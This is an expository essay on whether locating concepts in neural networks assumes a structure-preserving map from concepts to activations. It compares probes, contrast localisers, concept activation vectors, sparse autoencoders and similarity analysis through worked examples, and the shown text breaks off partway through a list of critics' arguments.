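# Does locating concepts in neural networks assume a structure-preserving map from concepts to activations?

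## Concepts, activations and the kinds of map between them

Concept localisation means identifying the part of a trained neural network that represents a concept. That part, here called a "carrier", may be a single neuron, a direction, a subspace or a larger component. A localisation claim relates concepts to the numbers a network computes, and it can be read in a weaker or a stronger way. On the weaker reading, the numbers are enough to tell whether the concept applies to an input. The stronger reading adds that relations among concepts reappear as relations among the numbers, so that, for example, the numbers for cat and dog are alike because the concepts are alike. Mathematicians call a map that preserves relations in this way a homomorphism. Whether localising a concept presupposes a homomorphism depends on which way the map runs and, above all, on which relations it has to preserve.

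### Units, layers and directions

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. In the simplest design, a unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a learned weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation for that input. A layer of n units therefore produces n activations per input, which form a vector, or equivalently a point in an n-dimensional space. Two photographs give two points, and one can measure the distance between them. The "geometry" of activations means little more than the positions of such points and the distances between them.

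A direction in that space is a list of weights w = (w₁, …, wₙ), one for each unit. The sum w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ gives the position of an activation vector x along it. A single unit is the special case with weight 1 for itself and 0 for all the others, so a claim about a neuron is a claim about a direction along one axis. A concept is linearly readable when, for some direction and some threshold, the sum exceeds the threshold for inputs where the concept applies and falls below it for the rest. In a layer with two units, this means that a straight line separates the two groups of points. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a concept from activations, and it often consists of just a direction and a threshold.

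Each layer has its own space, and distances in one layer do not carry over to the next. Plunkett, in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, points out that a network's internal representations reorganise the similarities among its inputs instead of copying them. Photographs of a cat and a dog in front of the same hedge are nearly identical pixel by pixel but may be far apart in a late layer. A statement about activation distances is therefore incomplete without specifying the layer.

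### What a concept is

Concepts are less clearly defined than activations. Researchers often use "concept" to mean a human category, such as dog. People can report relations between these categories without looking at any network, such as that a dog is an animal and is more like a cat than a lorry. In other work, a concept is a variable in a task, such as the digit to carry in an addition or whose move it is in a board game, and the rules of the task determine how the variables are related.

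The word "concept" is also used more loosely, for anything the network itself distinguishes, whether or not people have a name for it. This use appeals to anyone who suspects that trained networks divide their inputs in unfamiliar ways. But if the activations are the only evidence about a concept, they are also the only evidence about its relations with other concepts, and the claim that activations mirror those relations becomes true by construction. Testing the claim requires independent evidence about the relations, from human judgements or from the network's behaviour.

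### Five claims

Someone who says that a layer represents cat, dog, car and lorry may mean any of the following, listed roughly in order of how much each claim requires.

1. Correlation: the activations vary with the concept, so that knowing them improves a guess about whether it applies.
2. Distinctness: different concepts give different patterns of activation.
3. Separate carriers: each concept has a carrier of its own, which represents that concept and nothing else.
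4. Homomorphism: where a given relation holds among concepts, a corresponding relation holds among their activation patterns.
5. Isomorphism: the corresponding relation holds among the patterns exactly when the original holds among the concepts, and no two concepts share a pattern.

The order is only rough, because a network can have a separate carrier for every concept and preserve hardly any relation among them, or preserve many relations without a separate carrier for each concept. In the extreme case of separate carriers, each entity has its own unit, which Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) called a local representation in *Distributed Representations*. If cat, dog, car and lorry have one unit each, their patterns are (1,0,0,0), (0,1,0,0) and so on. Any two of these patterns are √2 apart, so cat is exactly as far from dog as from lorry, and nothing in the layer reflects the likeness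 between cats and dogs.

In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern over many units, and each unit helps represent many entities. Hinton and colleagues valued such representations because they help a network generalise. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, the connections from the units active for chimpanzee change. The pattern for gorilla shares many of those units, so the network's output for gorillas changes too. With one unit per animal, this happens only if the designer adds another mechanism, such as activation that spreads from one unit to its neighbours.

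Hinton and colleagues also described how a distributed code could represent a hierarchy of kinds. One part of the pattern is the same for all apes and represents the type, while the rest distinguishes one ape from another. More general types then correspond to smaller sets of units, and the relation between an instance and its type becomes the relation between a set of units and a smaller set inside it. No unit has to belong to chimpanzee alone, yet "is a kind of" has an exact counterpart in the units, so the homomorphism claim holds where the separate-carrier claim fails. This was a design supported by a very simple simulation, and it is not evidence that training produces such codes. Hinton and colleagues also kept some localisation. In a scheme they called "local at a global scale but global at a local scale", they put the doer of an action and its object in separate modules, each with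 many alternative patterns, so that roles have their own carriers but the things that fill them do not.

The separate-carrier claim has a longer history in the study of brains. Schierwagen (2018), in *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, writes it as an equation. An analyst breaks a capacity P of a system S into sub-capacities P₁, P₂, …, and then assumes that for each Pᵢ there is a physical component Sⱼ with an identical property, so that Pᵢ(S) = Pₖ(Sⱼ). Schierwagen objects that nothing guarantees a one-to-one match, because a function may spread over many components and a component may serve several functions. One can also usually break up a capacity in more than one way, and some cognitive scientists have looked to localisation to choose among the candidates. Localisation can do so only if the components correspond to one of them. These cautions apply to artificial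 networks as much as to brains. Schierwagen's larger conclusion, that cognitive science has to give up its founding assumption that reverse engineering will work, rests on a separate argument about biological systems and does not follow from the mismatch alone.

### Homomorphism and isomorphism

A relational structure is a set of things together with some relations on them. Let A and B be two such structures, and let S be the relation in B that corresponds to R in A. A function f from A to B is a homomorphism if, for every such pair of relations and all a₁, …, aₙ in A,

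R(a₁, …, aₙ) ⇒ S(f(a₁), …, f(aₙ)).

The definition requires the implication in only one direction. If cat and dog stand in R, their images must stand in S, but if cat and lorry do not stand in R, their images may or may not stand in S. A homomorphism can also map two different things to the same image.

A map that satisfies the condition with ⇔ in place of ⇒ is an embedding, in the terminology of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *First-order Model Theory*. Identity counts as one of the relations, so an embedding never maps two different things to the same thing. An embedding is an isomorphism if it is also onto, meaning that everything in B is the image of something in A. Its inverse is then also a homomorphism. Activation space contains infinitely many points that correspond to no concept on the list, so the map can be an isomorphism only if B is the set of patterns it assigns to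 concepts, not the whole space.

Some philosophical texts leave out the condition on the inverse and define an isomorphism as any homomorphism that is one-to-one and onto. Vernazzani uses such a definition in *Psychoneural Isomorphism*, taken from a logic textbook by Dunn and Hardegree. He notes in a footnote that the usual definition has a biconditional and says he amended the quotation, but the condition on the relations still runs in only one direction. Under this definition, a map that sends two unrelated concepts to two points, one to the left of the other, is an isomorphism. It is one-to-one and onto, and it preserves every relation among the concepts because there are none. But its inverse does not preserve "left of", because the concepts have no corresponding relation.

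In algebra the shorter definition is enough, because algebraic structures consist of operations. Suppose f is one-to-one and onto, and f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b). If u = f(a) and v = f(b), then the inverse of f takes u + v back to a + b, so it preserves addition too. But likeness and membership of a kind are relations, and for relations one has to check that both f and its inverse preserve them.

### Which way the map runs

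All these definitions take f to map concepts to activations, and talk of localisation suggests the same direction. The usual methods map activations to concepts instead. A probe takes an activation vector and outputs a prediction about the concept, and causal abstraction maps network states to the variables of a simpler algorithm. Such maps are many-to-one. For example, ten thousand photographs of cats give ten thousand different vectors, and a good classifier labels them all "cat".

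Inverting the classifier gives the set of all vectors it labels as cat, not a single vector for cat. If each vector gets only one label, the sets cannot overlap, so any accurate classifier gives different concepts different sets. But nothing follows about the distances between the sets or any other relation among them. To get a single point or direction for cat, a researcher has to choose how to define it, for instance as the average activation over cat photographs or as the weights of a probe, and the two may differ. A map from activations to concepts can also preserve structure, in the sense that changes on one side match changes on the other. This condition concerns what causes what, and it does not require similar concepts to have similar activations.

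### Four concepts on a rectangle

An example with four concepts and two units is enough to distinguish the claims. Suppose, for simplicity, that every photograph of a cat gives the same pair of activations (x₁, x₂), and likewise for dogs, cars and lorries, and that the four pairs sit at the corners of a 4-by-1 rectangle. The concepts have a single relation, "x is more like y than like z", which holds when x and y are the two animals or the two vehicles and z is of the other kind. This gives eight facts, two for each concept. For example, cat is more like dog than like car, and more like dog than like lorry. The corresponding relation between activations is "x is closer to y than to z".

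| | Layout A | Layout B | Layout C |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) |
| dog | (0,1) | (4,0) | (4,1) |
| car | (4,0) | (0,1) | (4,0) |
| lorry | (4,1) | (4,1) | (0,1) |
| Distance from cat to dog | 1 | 4 | 4.12 |
| Distance from cat to car | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Distance from cat to lorry | 4.12 | 4.12 | 1 |
| Similarity facts preserved, of 8 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Can a line separate animals from vehicles? | yes | yes | no |

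Layout A preserves all eight facts, so it is a homomorphism for this relation, and it maps the concepts one-to-one onto the four corners. It is not an isomorphism, because some comparisons hold in the layout but not among the concepts. For example, the rectangle's diagonal (√17, about 4.12) is slightly longer than its long side, so cat lies closer to car than to lorry. Each corner adds one such comparison. One could remove the mismatch by adding similarity in size to the conceptual structure, so that cat and car count as alike because each is the smaller of its kind. That would be a discovery about the layer if someone had size in mind beforehand, and an after-the-fact adjustment if not.

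Layout B swaps dog and car. Cat's nearest neighbour is now car, and dog has moved from distance 1 to distance 4. Half the similarity facts still hold, but only because the diagonals are still the longest distances. "Animal" is still as easy to read as before, because the second unit gives 0 for both animals and 1 for both vehicles. A probe for "animal" would be perfectly accurate on either layout, but concluding from its accuracy that the layer puts animals close together would be wrong for B.

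In layout C, the animals occupy opposite corners of the rectangle. A line can still separate any one concept from the other three, as it can for any corner of a rectangle. For example, x₁ + 4x₂ < 2 holds only for cat. But no line puts both animals on one side and both vehicles on the other, because the segment from cat to dog and the segment from car to lorry have the same midpoint, (2, ½). The value of a weighted sum at a midpoint is the average of its values at the two ends, so at (2, ½) it would have to be above the threshold if both animals were, and below it if both vehicles were. The two activations together still distinguish the categories, since the product (x₁ − 2)(x₂ − ½) is positive for both animals and negative for both vehicles, but neither activation alone is enough to tell an animal from a vehicle.

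Layouts A and B have different distances but are related by a linear transformation. Shrinking B's first axis by a factor of four and stretching its second by the same factor puts cat and dog 1 apart and the vehicles 4 away, which is layout A with its axes exchanged. A linear readout can absorb this rescaling in its weights, so the same distinctions remain linearly readable even though the distances change. Anyone who says that activation distances match conceptual similarity has therefore chosen a way to measure distance and should justify that choice, preferably by how later layers use the activations. No linear transformation turns C into A, because the animal and vehicle segments cross in C, and any linear map leaves them intersecting.

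The choice of relation matters as much as the yardstick. Layout B gets similarity wrong but an analogy right, because the steps from cat to dog and from car to lorry are both (4, 0). For any one-to-one map, we can also stipulate that two patterns are "related" exactly when their concepts are, which makes the map an isomorphism by definition. The homomorphism and isomorphism claims are therefore informative about a network only if somebody has fixed in advance which relation among activations is relevant.

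### Köhler's isomorphism and the second-order kind

Psychologists argued about maps of this sort long before there were neural networks to probe. In *Gestalt Psychology*, Köhler (1929) proposed that conscious experience and the brain processes beneath it share a structure. He wrote that the order we experience in space is "always structurally identical with a functional order" among brain processes. Luchins records that Kurt Koffka, who like Köhler was a Gestalt psychologist and studied perception as organised wholes, credited Max Wertheimer with stating the principle first and Köhler with working it out. Köhler wanted something more definite than the "parallelism" between mind and body that psychology had inherited from Gustav Fechner, the founder of psychophysics. He also wanted a way to learn about brain processes that nobody could observe in 1929. If they shared a structure with experience,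 people's descriptions of what they saw would be informative about them. According to a memoir of Köhler from the National Academies Press, he took these processes to be electrical currents flowing across well-defined regions of the brain.

Köhler never formally defined isomorphism. He called it a postulate in 1938 and later a hypothesis that needed one test after another. Vernazzani finds that Köhler and his successors used it in four ways. Its metaphysical use was as evidence that mind and brain are one thing, and its heuristic use was to guide the search for neural structures. Its explanatory use was to account for why a percept has the structure it has, and its intertheoretic use was to connect descriptions of experience to neuroscience.

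Vernazzani is sceptical about all of them. Against the metaphysical role, he points out that the natural numbers and an endless sequence of years have the same structure, but nobody thinks years are numbers. An isomorphism holds between mathematical models of things, and the choice of model depends on one's purposes. A coffee mug and a doughnut have different shapes in ordinary geometry but the same shape in topology, which ignores stretching. Even in topology, neither explains the other's shape. By the same reasoning, a match between a model of experience and a model of the visual cortex doesn't explain how the cortex performs its computations. He regards the proposal to join two sciences as a version of theoretical reduction that working neuroscientists seldom pursue. He allows only that a match might help to show that a description of experience is robust.

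His case against the heuristic role is that researchers must already have found the relevant neural structure, usually by intervening on it, before they can model it and compare. This seems to overlook that expecting a match can help researchers decide which of many candidates to examine first, even if they can establish the match only at the end. But the point about models applies to networks with little change. Whether layouts A and B match depends on whether one's model of the layer includes its distances or only what a line can separate.

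Köhler compared an experience with its own brain process. In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman moved the comparison up a level, to the relations among external objects on one side and the relations among the corresponding internal representations on the other. They called this a second-order isomorphism. The internal state for a square need not be square in any sense. It should, however, be closer to the state for a rectangle than to the state for a flash of green light. Written out, with d for the dissimilarity of two objects and D for the distance between their representations, the full condition is

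d(x, y) < d(u, v) ⇔ D(f(x), f(y)) < D(f(u), f(v))

for all pairs of objects. Mathematically this is nothing new: it is an ordinary isomorphism for one particular relation, the comparison of similarities. What it removes is any need for a representation to resemble the thing it represents, which makes it far more suitable for vectors of activations than Köhler's principle was. It also comes in degrees. A weaker version requires only that each thing keep its nearest neighbour. Layout A satisfies that version and misses the full condition by the small difference between 4 and 4.12, while B and C fail even the weaker one.

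Neuroscientists have since built a method on the idea, in which they compare tables of dissimilarities among patterns of brain activity. *Second order isomorphism*, a later reinterpretation, attributes difficulties with the usual reading to its treating representations as static. It proposes giving the representations and their relations an active role, so that a collection of such units can perform analogies. The rectangle illustrates the worry, because four patterns could sit at exactly the right distances from one another in a layer whose output no later layer uses.

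## What each method of locating a concept takes for granted

Almost every method for locating a concept returns an answer, whatever the network is like. Some unit always has the highest score, and the averages of two groups of activation vectors nearly always differ. A method usually needs little more than labelled inputs to run. Researchers make stronger assumptions when they describe the output as "the dog neuron", "the language network" or "the direction for truth".

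### Choosing neurons by their response

The most direct method examines one unit at a time. A researcher runs labelled inputs through the network, notes which of them activate the unit, and compares this set with the inputs to which the concept applies. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, use the F1 score for the comparison. If N is the set of inputs that activate the unit and C the set that falls under the concept, then

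F1 = 2|N ∩ C| / (|N| + |C|),

which is 1 when the two sets coincide and 0 when they have nothing in common. Suppose a unit is active for 100 photographs, 80 of which show dogs, and the collection contains 120 dog photographs in all. Its score for dog is 160/220, or about 0.73. The output of the method is a ranking of units by such scores.

Network dissection, a method for image networks, also looks at where in the image a unit responds. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, describes how it matches the region that most strongly activates a unit with regions labelled by an image-segmentation program. Bau and colleagues used it to find an "airplane" unit in a network that classified scenes such as airfields and hangars. Räz objects that the method can only choose from the program's fixed list of labels, and that one region fits several descriptions.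 The network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see a plane.

A high F1 score is direct evidence that a unit responds to dogs, which is a claim of correlation. Calling the unit "the dog neuron" adds a claim about separate carriers, that it represents dogs and nothing else. The score doesn't establish this, because the other 20 photographs might all show wolves or all show lorries, and another unit may score 0.72.

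Zhang and colleagues also work out when a single unit can pick out a concept exactly, for units that are active when a weighted sum exceeds a threshold. One such unit is enough if and only if the convex hull of the concept's points (in two dimensions, the area inside a rubber band stretched around them) does not touch the hull of all the other points. No single unit can pick out the animals in layout C of the rectangle, because the two hulls are the diagonals, which cross. But a pair of units can, if unit P is active when x₁ − 4x₂ < 2 and unit Q is active when x₁ − 4x₂ > −2. The value of x₁ − 4x₂ is 0 for cat and dog, so both animals activate P and Q. It is 4 for car, which activates only Q, and −4 for lorry, which activates only P. The two units are therefore active together only for animals, but someone who ranked units individually would find two imperfect animal detectors, each with an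 F1 of 0.8.

### Localisers from brain imaging

The position of the language system varies between brains, so neuroscientists locate it separately in each person by contrasting responses to two sets of stimuli. People read English sentences and, as a control, strings of non-words. The score of each voxel, a small cube of tissue in the scan, is the difference between its two responses (*Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, 2025). One widely used set has 160 sentences and 160 strings of non-words, all 12 words long (*TopoLM*, 2024). For other abilities, researchers change the stimuli and keep the procedure. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) gives the example of theory of mind, the ability to track what other people believe. To find the regions involved, researchers contrast responses to stories about a person who has a false belief with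 responses to stories about a picture that contains false information.

The recipe for language models is nearly the same. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), the contrast is between grammatical sentences and ungrammatical counterparts. The researchers record each unit's activation at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of every sentence, drop the sign, and compute Welch's t-statistic,

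t = (m₁ − m₀) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀),

where m, s² and n are the mean, the variance and the number of sentences in each condition. They then keep the 1% of units with the largest t. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) keeps 5% of the units in each module instead. Such a cut-off is the analyst's choice, and it determines how large the "grammar network" will be, although the agreement study repeated its key analyses with 0.5% and 5% and found that the results held. Dropping the sign has a less obvious effect. A unit that gives about −3 for grammatical sentences and about 3 for ungrammatical ones separates the conditions perfectly, but its t is close to 0.

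Calling the selected units a model's language network assumes that the control stimuli differ from the others only in the ability of interest, that the units serve only that ability, and that the model depends on them. The second assumption is the separate-carrier claim applied to a group of units. The third is causal, and none of the five claims covers it. AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) supported it for language by showing that the model performed worse when they set the selected units to zero. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) calls their inference flawed. More generally, it warns that zeroing units can do damage unrelated to the units' importance, and that performance can fall even if the analyst has missed many of the relevant units.

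Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested the causal assumption in 11 language models and 5 vision-language models in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. They located theory-of-mind units with 10 false-belief and 10 false-photograph stories, and mathematics units by contrasting hard with easy arithmetic. Zeroing the top 1% of units did no more damage on the matching benchmarks than zeroing random units or the lowest-ranked 1%. On one mathematics benchmark, zeroing the lowest-ranked units did significantly more damage. Zeroing the mathematics units even hurt performance on theory-of-mind tests more than zeroing the theory-of-mind units did. The localisers found units that respond differently to two sets of stimuli, which the ranking guarantees, but not units on which the task especially depends. Jamaa and colleagues suggest that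 larger and more varied stimulus sets might do better, so the result counts against these two localisers more than against contrasts in general.

The measure of importance can also affect which language appears localisable, and how cleanly. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports a search for language-selective neurons in 17 models, which ranked neurons by their activation multiplied by the gradient. Switching off the neurons selected for Chinese hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models. The converse effect, for neurons selected for English, was less reliable, and both effects were significant in only 5 models. The combined effect was positive in all 17, so the models do seem to have contained something specific to each language.

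### Probes and differences in means

A linear probe uses all the units in a layer together. A researcher fits its weights w and bias b so that w·h + b is positive for an activation vector h only where the concept applies. The output is w, b and an accuracy. The accuracy has to come from held-out inputs, because a probe can usually fit any labels perfectly when the layer has more units than there are training examples.

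If the probe's accuracy on new inputs is high, the layer carries linearly readable information about the concept. This establishes the correlation claim and, so far as the probe is accurate, that inputs with and without the concept have distinct activation patterns. It doesn't require the layer to represent other concepts in any particular way, or show that the network uses the information. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, cite a probe by Bürger and colleagues that distinguished true from false statements with 94% accuracy, after some preprocessing, using activations from layer 12 of the 2024 model Llama-3-8B. They take such probes to show that the model determines the truth of a statement by its middle layers, even if it later outputs something false. The accuracy alone supports the weaker conclusion that true and false statements of the kind tested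 produce different activations in that layer.

A difference in means needs no fitting. One averages the activations for inputs with the concept and for inputs without it, and subtracts:

v = mean(h | concept present) − mean(h | concept absent).

Researchers often use v for steering, which means adding a multiple of it to the activations while the network runs. To claim that adding v adds the concept, they have to assume a consistent offset, meaning that the step from an input without the concept to an otherwise similar input with it is about the same everywhere. They can compute the average step whether or not this is true. In layout A, the average step from animals to vehicles is (4, 0), which is exactly the step from cat to car and from dog to lorry. In layout C, the animals and the vehicles both average (2, ½), so the difference is zero even though no animal shares a pattern with a vehicle.

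A consistent offset is a preserved relation, since pairs that differ in the same way conceptually also differ in the same way in activation space. Anyone who relies on such an offset therefore assumes a homomorphism, but only for this relation. For example, Layout B has a consistent offset of (0, 1) from animals to vehicles, but still places cat next to car.

### Which changes of coordinates a claim survives

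Probe weights and mean differences are both lists of n numbers, and researchers often compare them or use one in place of the other. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the two are different kinds of object. A mean difference is a displacement from one activation vector to another, whereas a probe turns an activation vector into a number.

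If the displacement v and the probe w are both (1, 1), the cosine between them is 1, and moving along v raises the probe's readout by 1·1 + 1·1 = 2. Scaling the first axis by 2 and the second by ½ turns every activation vector (x₁, x₂) into (2x₁, ½x₂). Since v is the difference between two such vectors, it becomes (2, 0.5). To give the same readings as before, the probe must be scaled by the inverse factors, ½ and 2, so w becomes (0.5, 2). Moving along v still raises the readout by 2·0.5 + 0.5·2 = 2, but the cosine falls to 2/4.25, or about 0.47, an angle of about 62 degrees.

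If the activations change by h′ = Ah + t, where A is an invertible matrix and t a fixed shift, then a displacement v becomes v′ = Av and a probe w becomes w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw. Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, no rule for turning probes into displacements stays consistent under all such changes, except the useless rule that turns every probe into zero. To convert between probes and displacements, a researcher therefore has to choose how to measure lengths and angles.

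This matters because training often does not settle the coordinates. Some units output their weighted sum when it is positive and 0 otherwise. Doubling such a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights doubles its activation but leaves the network's output unchanged. Yao and colleagues give an example from transformers, the architecture of current language models. Attention compares a query vector with key vectors by taking dot products. Multiplying the queries by an invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose leaves these products unchanged but can change the angles between keys. A memory-saving method that discards keys by their cosine similarity could therefore discard different ones in two models that compute the same function. This transformation does not affect the residual stream, the running sum of vectors to which each transformer layer adds, so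 it gives no reason to distrust angles there.

Yao and colleagues conclude that a claim about a representation should specify four things: which changes of coordinates merely redescribe the representation, what kind of object the claim concerns, which procedure produces that object, and what property the object is supposed to have. A claim is stronger if it holds under more changes of coordinates. Any invertible linear change preserves the dimension of a subspace. Only shifts, rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve cosines, and all of these except scaling also preserve distances.

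Yao and colleagues use as one example the work of Arditi and colleagues on how chat models refuse requests. Arditi and colleagues used a single mean-difference vector for two interventions. They added the vector to activations, where its length matters, and removed its direction from activations, where its length doesn't matter. Yao and colleagues accept that both interventions worked, but they think neither result establishes the conclusion drawn from the two together, that there is one refusal direction.

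Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about the model people use. But they hold that this is a fact only about that training run until someone shows that it recurs in others. Their argument is about what claims mean, and it doesn't establish how often a different choice of coordinates would overturn a published finding.

### Concept activation vectors

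Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in 2018, and in these the switch from probe to displacement is part of the method. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, set out the steps. A researcher collects images that show a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images, and trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart in some layer. The concept activation vector v is the classifier's weight vector, perpendicular to the boundary. To test whether a class such as zebra depends on stripes, one takes a tiny step along v from the activation a(x) of each zebra image x and checks whether the output for zebra rises. With ∇h for the gradient of that output with respect to the activations, the rate of change is

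S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v.

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive. Researchers compare it with the scores of vectors fitted to random images. Those scores are usually close to 0.5.

By the rules of Yao and colleagues, stretching the activations can change the sign of this score, even though the network computes the same function and the classifier sorts the images as before. Suppose that v = (1, 1) and that the gradient for some image is (1, −0.5), so that S = 0.5. After the same stretch by 2 and ½, the gradient changes as a probe does, to (0.5, −1), and the classifier's weights become (0.5, 2). Now S = 0.25 − 2 = −1.75, so the image counts against the concept's influence instead of for it. If v were a mean difference, it would become (2, 0.5), and S would still be 0.5.

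Nicolson and colleagues examined other ways the label on such a vector can mislead. They built a synthetic dataset, Elements, so that they would know which concepts a network should use. Each image contains four objects, and they control every object's colour, brightness, size, shape, texture, texture shift and position. The classes are combinations of concepts, such as "striped triangles", so an accurate network has to respond to stripes and triangles. They trained small convolutional networks on several versions of Elements and also studied ResNet-50, a standard photograph classifier.

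Nicolson and colleagues call two vectors for the same concept consistent if adding one in an earlier layer always has the same effect as adding the other in a later layer. They prove that this requires the computation between the layers to be linear, apart from a part that repeats exactly along the vector. Networks are not linear, so exact consistency is unlikely, and different layers can lead to opposite conclusions. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" seemed to have a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next, although probes could read shapes from both with more than 93% accuracy. The researchers measured agreement on a scale from 0, when the layers split evenly between positive and negative, to 1, when they all agree. The average was 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for ResNet-50, and complete disagreement occurred in 5.5% and 2.1% of cases. Complete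 disagreement is uncommon, but a researcher who tests only one layer can't tell when it has occurred.

Concept vectors can also be entangled, meaning that the vector for one concept responds to another as well. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of Elements. In E1, colours and shapes occurred independently. In E2, only triangles could be red, and in E3, red objects and triangles always coincided. The vectors for red and triangle showed no positive association in E1, were slightly similar in E2 and were almost the same in E3. In the E2 network, red also got a high TCAV score for "striped triangles", a class whose definition does not mention colour. Nicolson and colleagues consider this score misleading, because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images containing striped triangles and so was unlikely to be using red. But the network could use red and still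 be this accurate, because every red object in E2 is a triangle, so counting red as extra evidence for a triangle need not cause any mistakes.

The choice of examples can by itself change how similar two concept vectors are. Nicolson and colleagues found that the vector for red pointed away from those for blue and green, and concluded that the network had encoded that an object has only one colour. But their examples of red contained only red objects, while the comparison images were random and so contained other colours. A classifier trained on these images would learn to treat blue as evidence against red even if the network represented the two colours independently. Such effects can be large. In a test on skin lesions, using comparison images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature in question, the vector for regular vascular structures was most similar to the one for irregular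 vascular structures, its opposite. This pattern disappeared with random comparison images, but the classifiers then reached only 50–65% accuracy. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of vectors gave meaningful TCAV scores for the medical concepts.

The same word can also name different vectors depending on where the concept appears in the example images. A convolutional layer keeps a grid of locations, and a vector for "striped" has separate weights for each one. When all the example stripes were on the left, the weights on the right were close to zero. For the class "striped triangles on the left", a vector made from left-hand stripes scored high, while one made from right-hand stripes often did no better than chance.

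### Sparse autoencoders

All the methods so far begin with a concept that the researcher supplies. A sparse autoencoder begins with nothing but activation vectors, and people attach concepts to its output afterwards. In a common version that Zhang and colleagues describe, the autoencoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list of non-negative coefficients a, and then turns those back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

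a = max(0, W₁(x − b₀) + b₁), x̂ = W₂a + b₂.

Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and most or all of the biases b to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second, which uses the sum of the coefficients, pushes most of them to 0. Each column of W₂ is a direction in the original layer. A researcher looks at the inputs with the largest coefficients for that direction and names what they have in common. Räz's problem arises here too, because several names can fit the same examples.

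The method runs on any activations, but its directions are informative only if the layer combines a few of them at a time. Yao and colleagues point out that reconstruction alone cannot determine the directions. For any invertible matrix B, replacing W₂ with W₂B and a with B⁻¹a gives the same x̂. The penalty on the coefficients favours one set of directions over the others. This reduces the ambiguity but does not generally eliminate it, so separately trained autoencoders may find different directions.

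Calling one of these directions "the tiger feature" again makes the separate-carrier claim. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the match between features and concepts can be many-to-many. In their illustration, tigers activate features 1, 2 and 4, and cars also activate feature 4. Relations among concepts don't have to carry over either. If training achieved the ideal of one feature per concept, the coefficients for cat, dog, car and lorry would be a local code, and any likeness between cat and dog would appear only in the angles between their directions.

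### Representational similarity analysis

Similarity analysis tests the relations themselves. Keller and Eisenmann trace it to work by Kriegeskorte and colleagues on brain activity in 2008, which Mehrer and colleagues applied to deep networks in 2020. The researcher measures the distance D(i, j) between the activation vectors for every pair of stimuli and obtains a second table of dissimilarities d(i, j) from another source, such as people's judgements. The result is the correlation between the two tables,

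ρ = corr(d(i, j), D(i, j)) over all pairs i < j,

often computed on ranks, so that only the order of the distances counts. This measures how nearly the layer satisfies the condition for a second-order isomorphism.

Of the rectangle's six pairs, two are within a kind (cat–dog and car–lorry) and four are mixed. If the pairs within a kind have a conceptual dissimilarity of 0 and the mixed pairs have a dissimilarity of 1, the rank correlation is 0.87 for layout A, 0 for layout B and −0.87 for layout C. Layout A falls short of 1 because the four mixed pairs are equally dissimilar as concepts but lie at two different distances. Layout B scores 0 even though a probe for "animal" is perfect on it, and these results are compatible because the two methods measure different things.

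But similarity analysis needs a measure of distance and an independent source of conceptual dissimilarities. It yields one number for the layer and does not identify a carrier for cat or any other concept. That number also depends on the coordinates, as the scores of A and B show.

A method can use a whole layer without comparing relations. In *Finding Concept Representations in Neural Networks with Self-Organizing Maps*, d'Aquin (2023) sorted a layer's activation vectors into a 15-by-15 grid that groups similar vectors together. He then compared where the examples of a concept, such as French painters, fell on the grid with where the whole dataset fell. His preferred measure was the relative entropy Σ p log(p/q), where p and q are the shares of the concept's examples and of all examples in each cell. It is large when the concept's examples are distributed very differently from the whole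 dataset. A large value supports the correlation claim for the layer without requiring a direction, a single unit or any match between distances.

The table gives the usual interpretation of each method's output. Most of the methods need only separability or a consistent offset, though several of these interpretations also assume that a concept has a separate carrier. Only similarity analysis measures whether activations preserve the relations among several concepts. Testing whether the network uses what a method finds requires an intervention, which some methods, such as distributed alignment search, include in the search itself.

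| Method | Output | Needed to run it | Usual reading | What must be true for that reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response of single units | Ranking of units | Labelled inputs | "The dog neuron" | Separate carriers |
| Contrast localiser | Top few per cent of units | Two sets of stimuli and a cut-off | "The language network" | Separate carriers, as a group; matched controls; causal role |
| Linear probe | Weights, bias, accuracy | Labelled inputs | "The layer encodes truth" | Correlation, in the form of linear separability |
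| Difference in means | Displacement | Labelled inputs | "Adding this adds the concept" | Consistent offset (homomorphism for one relation); causal role |
| Concept activation vector with TCAV | Weight vector and share of inputs | Examples, comparison images, gradients | "The class depends on stripes" | Linear separability; a vector for that concept alone; a justified choice of coordinates |
| Sparse autoencoder | Directions and coefficients | Activations only | "The tiger feature" | Sparse sums of directions; separate carriers |
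| Representational similarity analysis | One correlation per layer | A distance measure and independent dissimilarities | "The layer mirrors conceptual similarity" | Homomorphism for similarity, tested by degree; isomorphism if the match is perfect |

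## The view that localisation wrongly assumes a one-to-one mirror of concepts

Calling something "the dog neuron" or "the tiger feature" makes sense only if concepts have separate carriers. Critics say that researchers take this for granted, and that for many networks it is false. They wrote decades apart and about very different networks, but most of their objections fit into one argument:

1. Researchers start from a list of concepts that people use.
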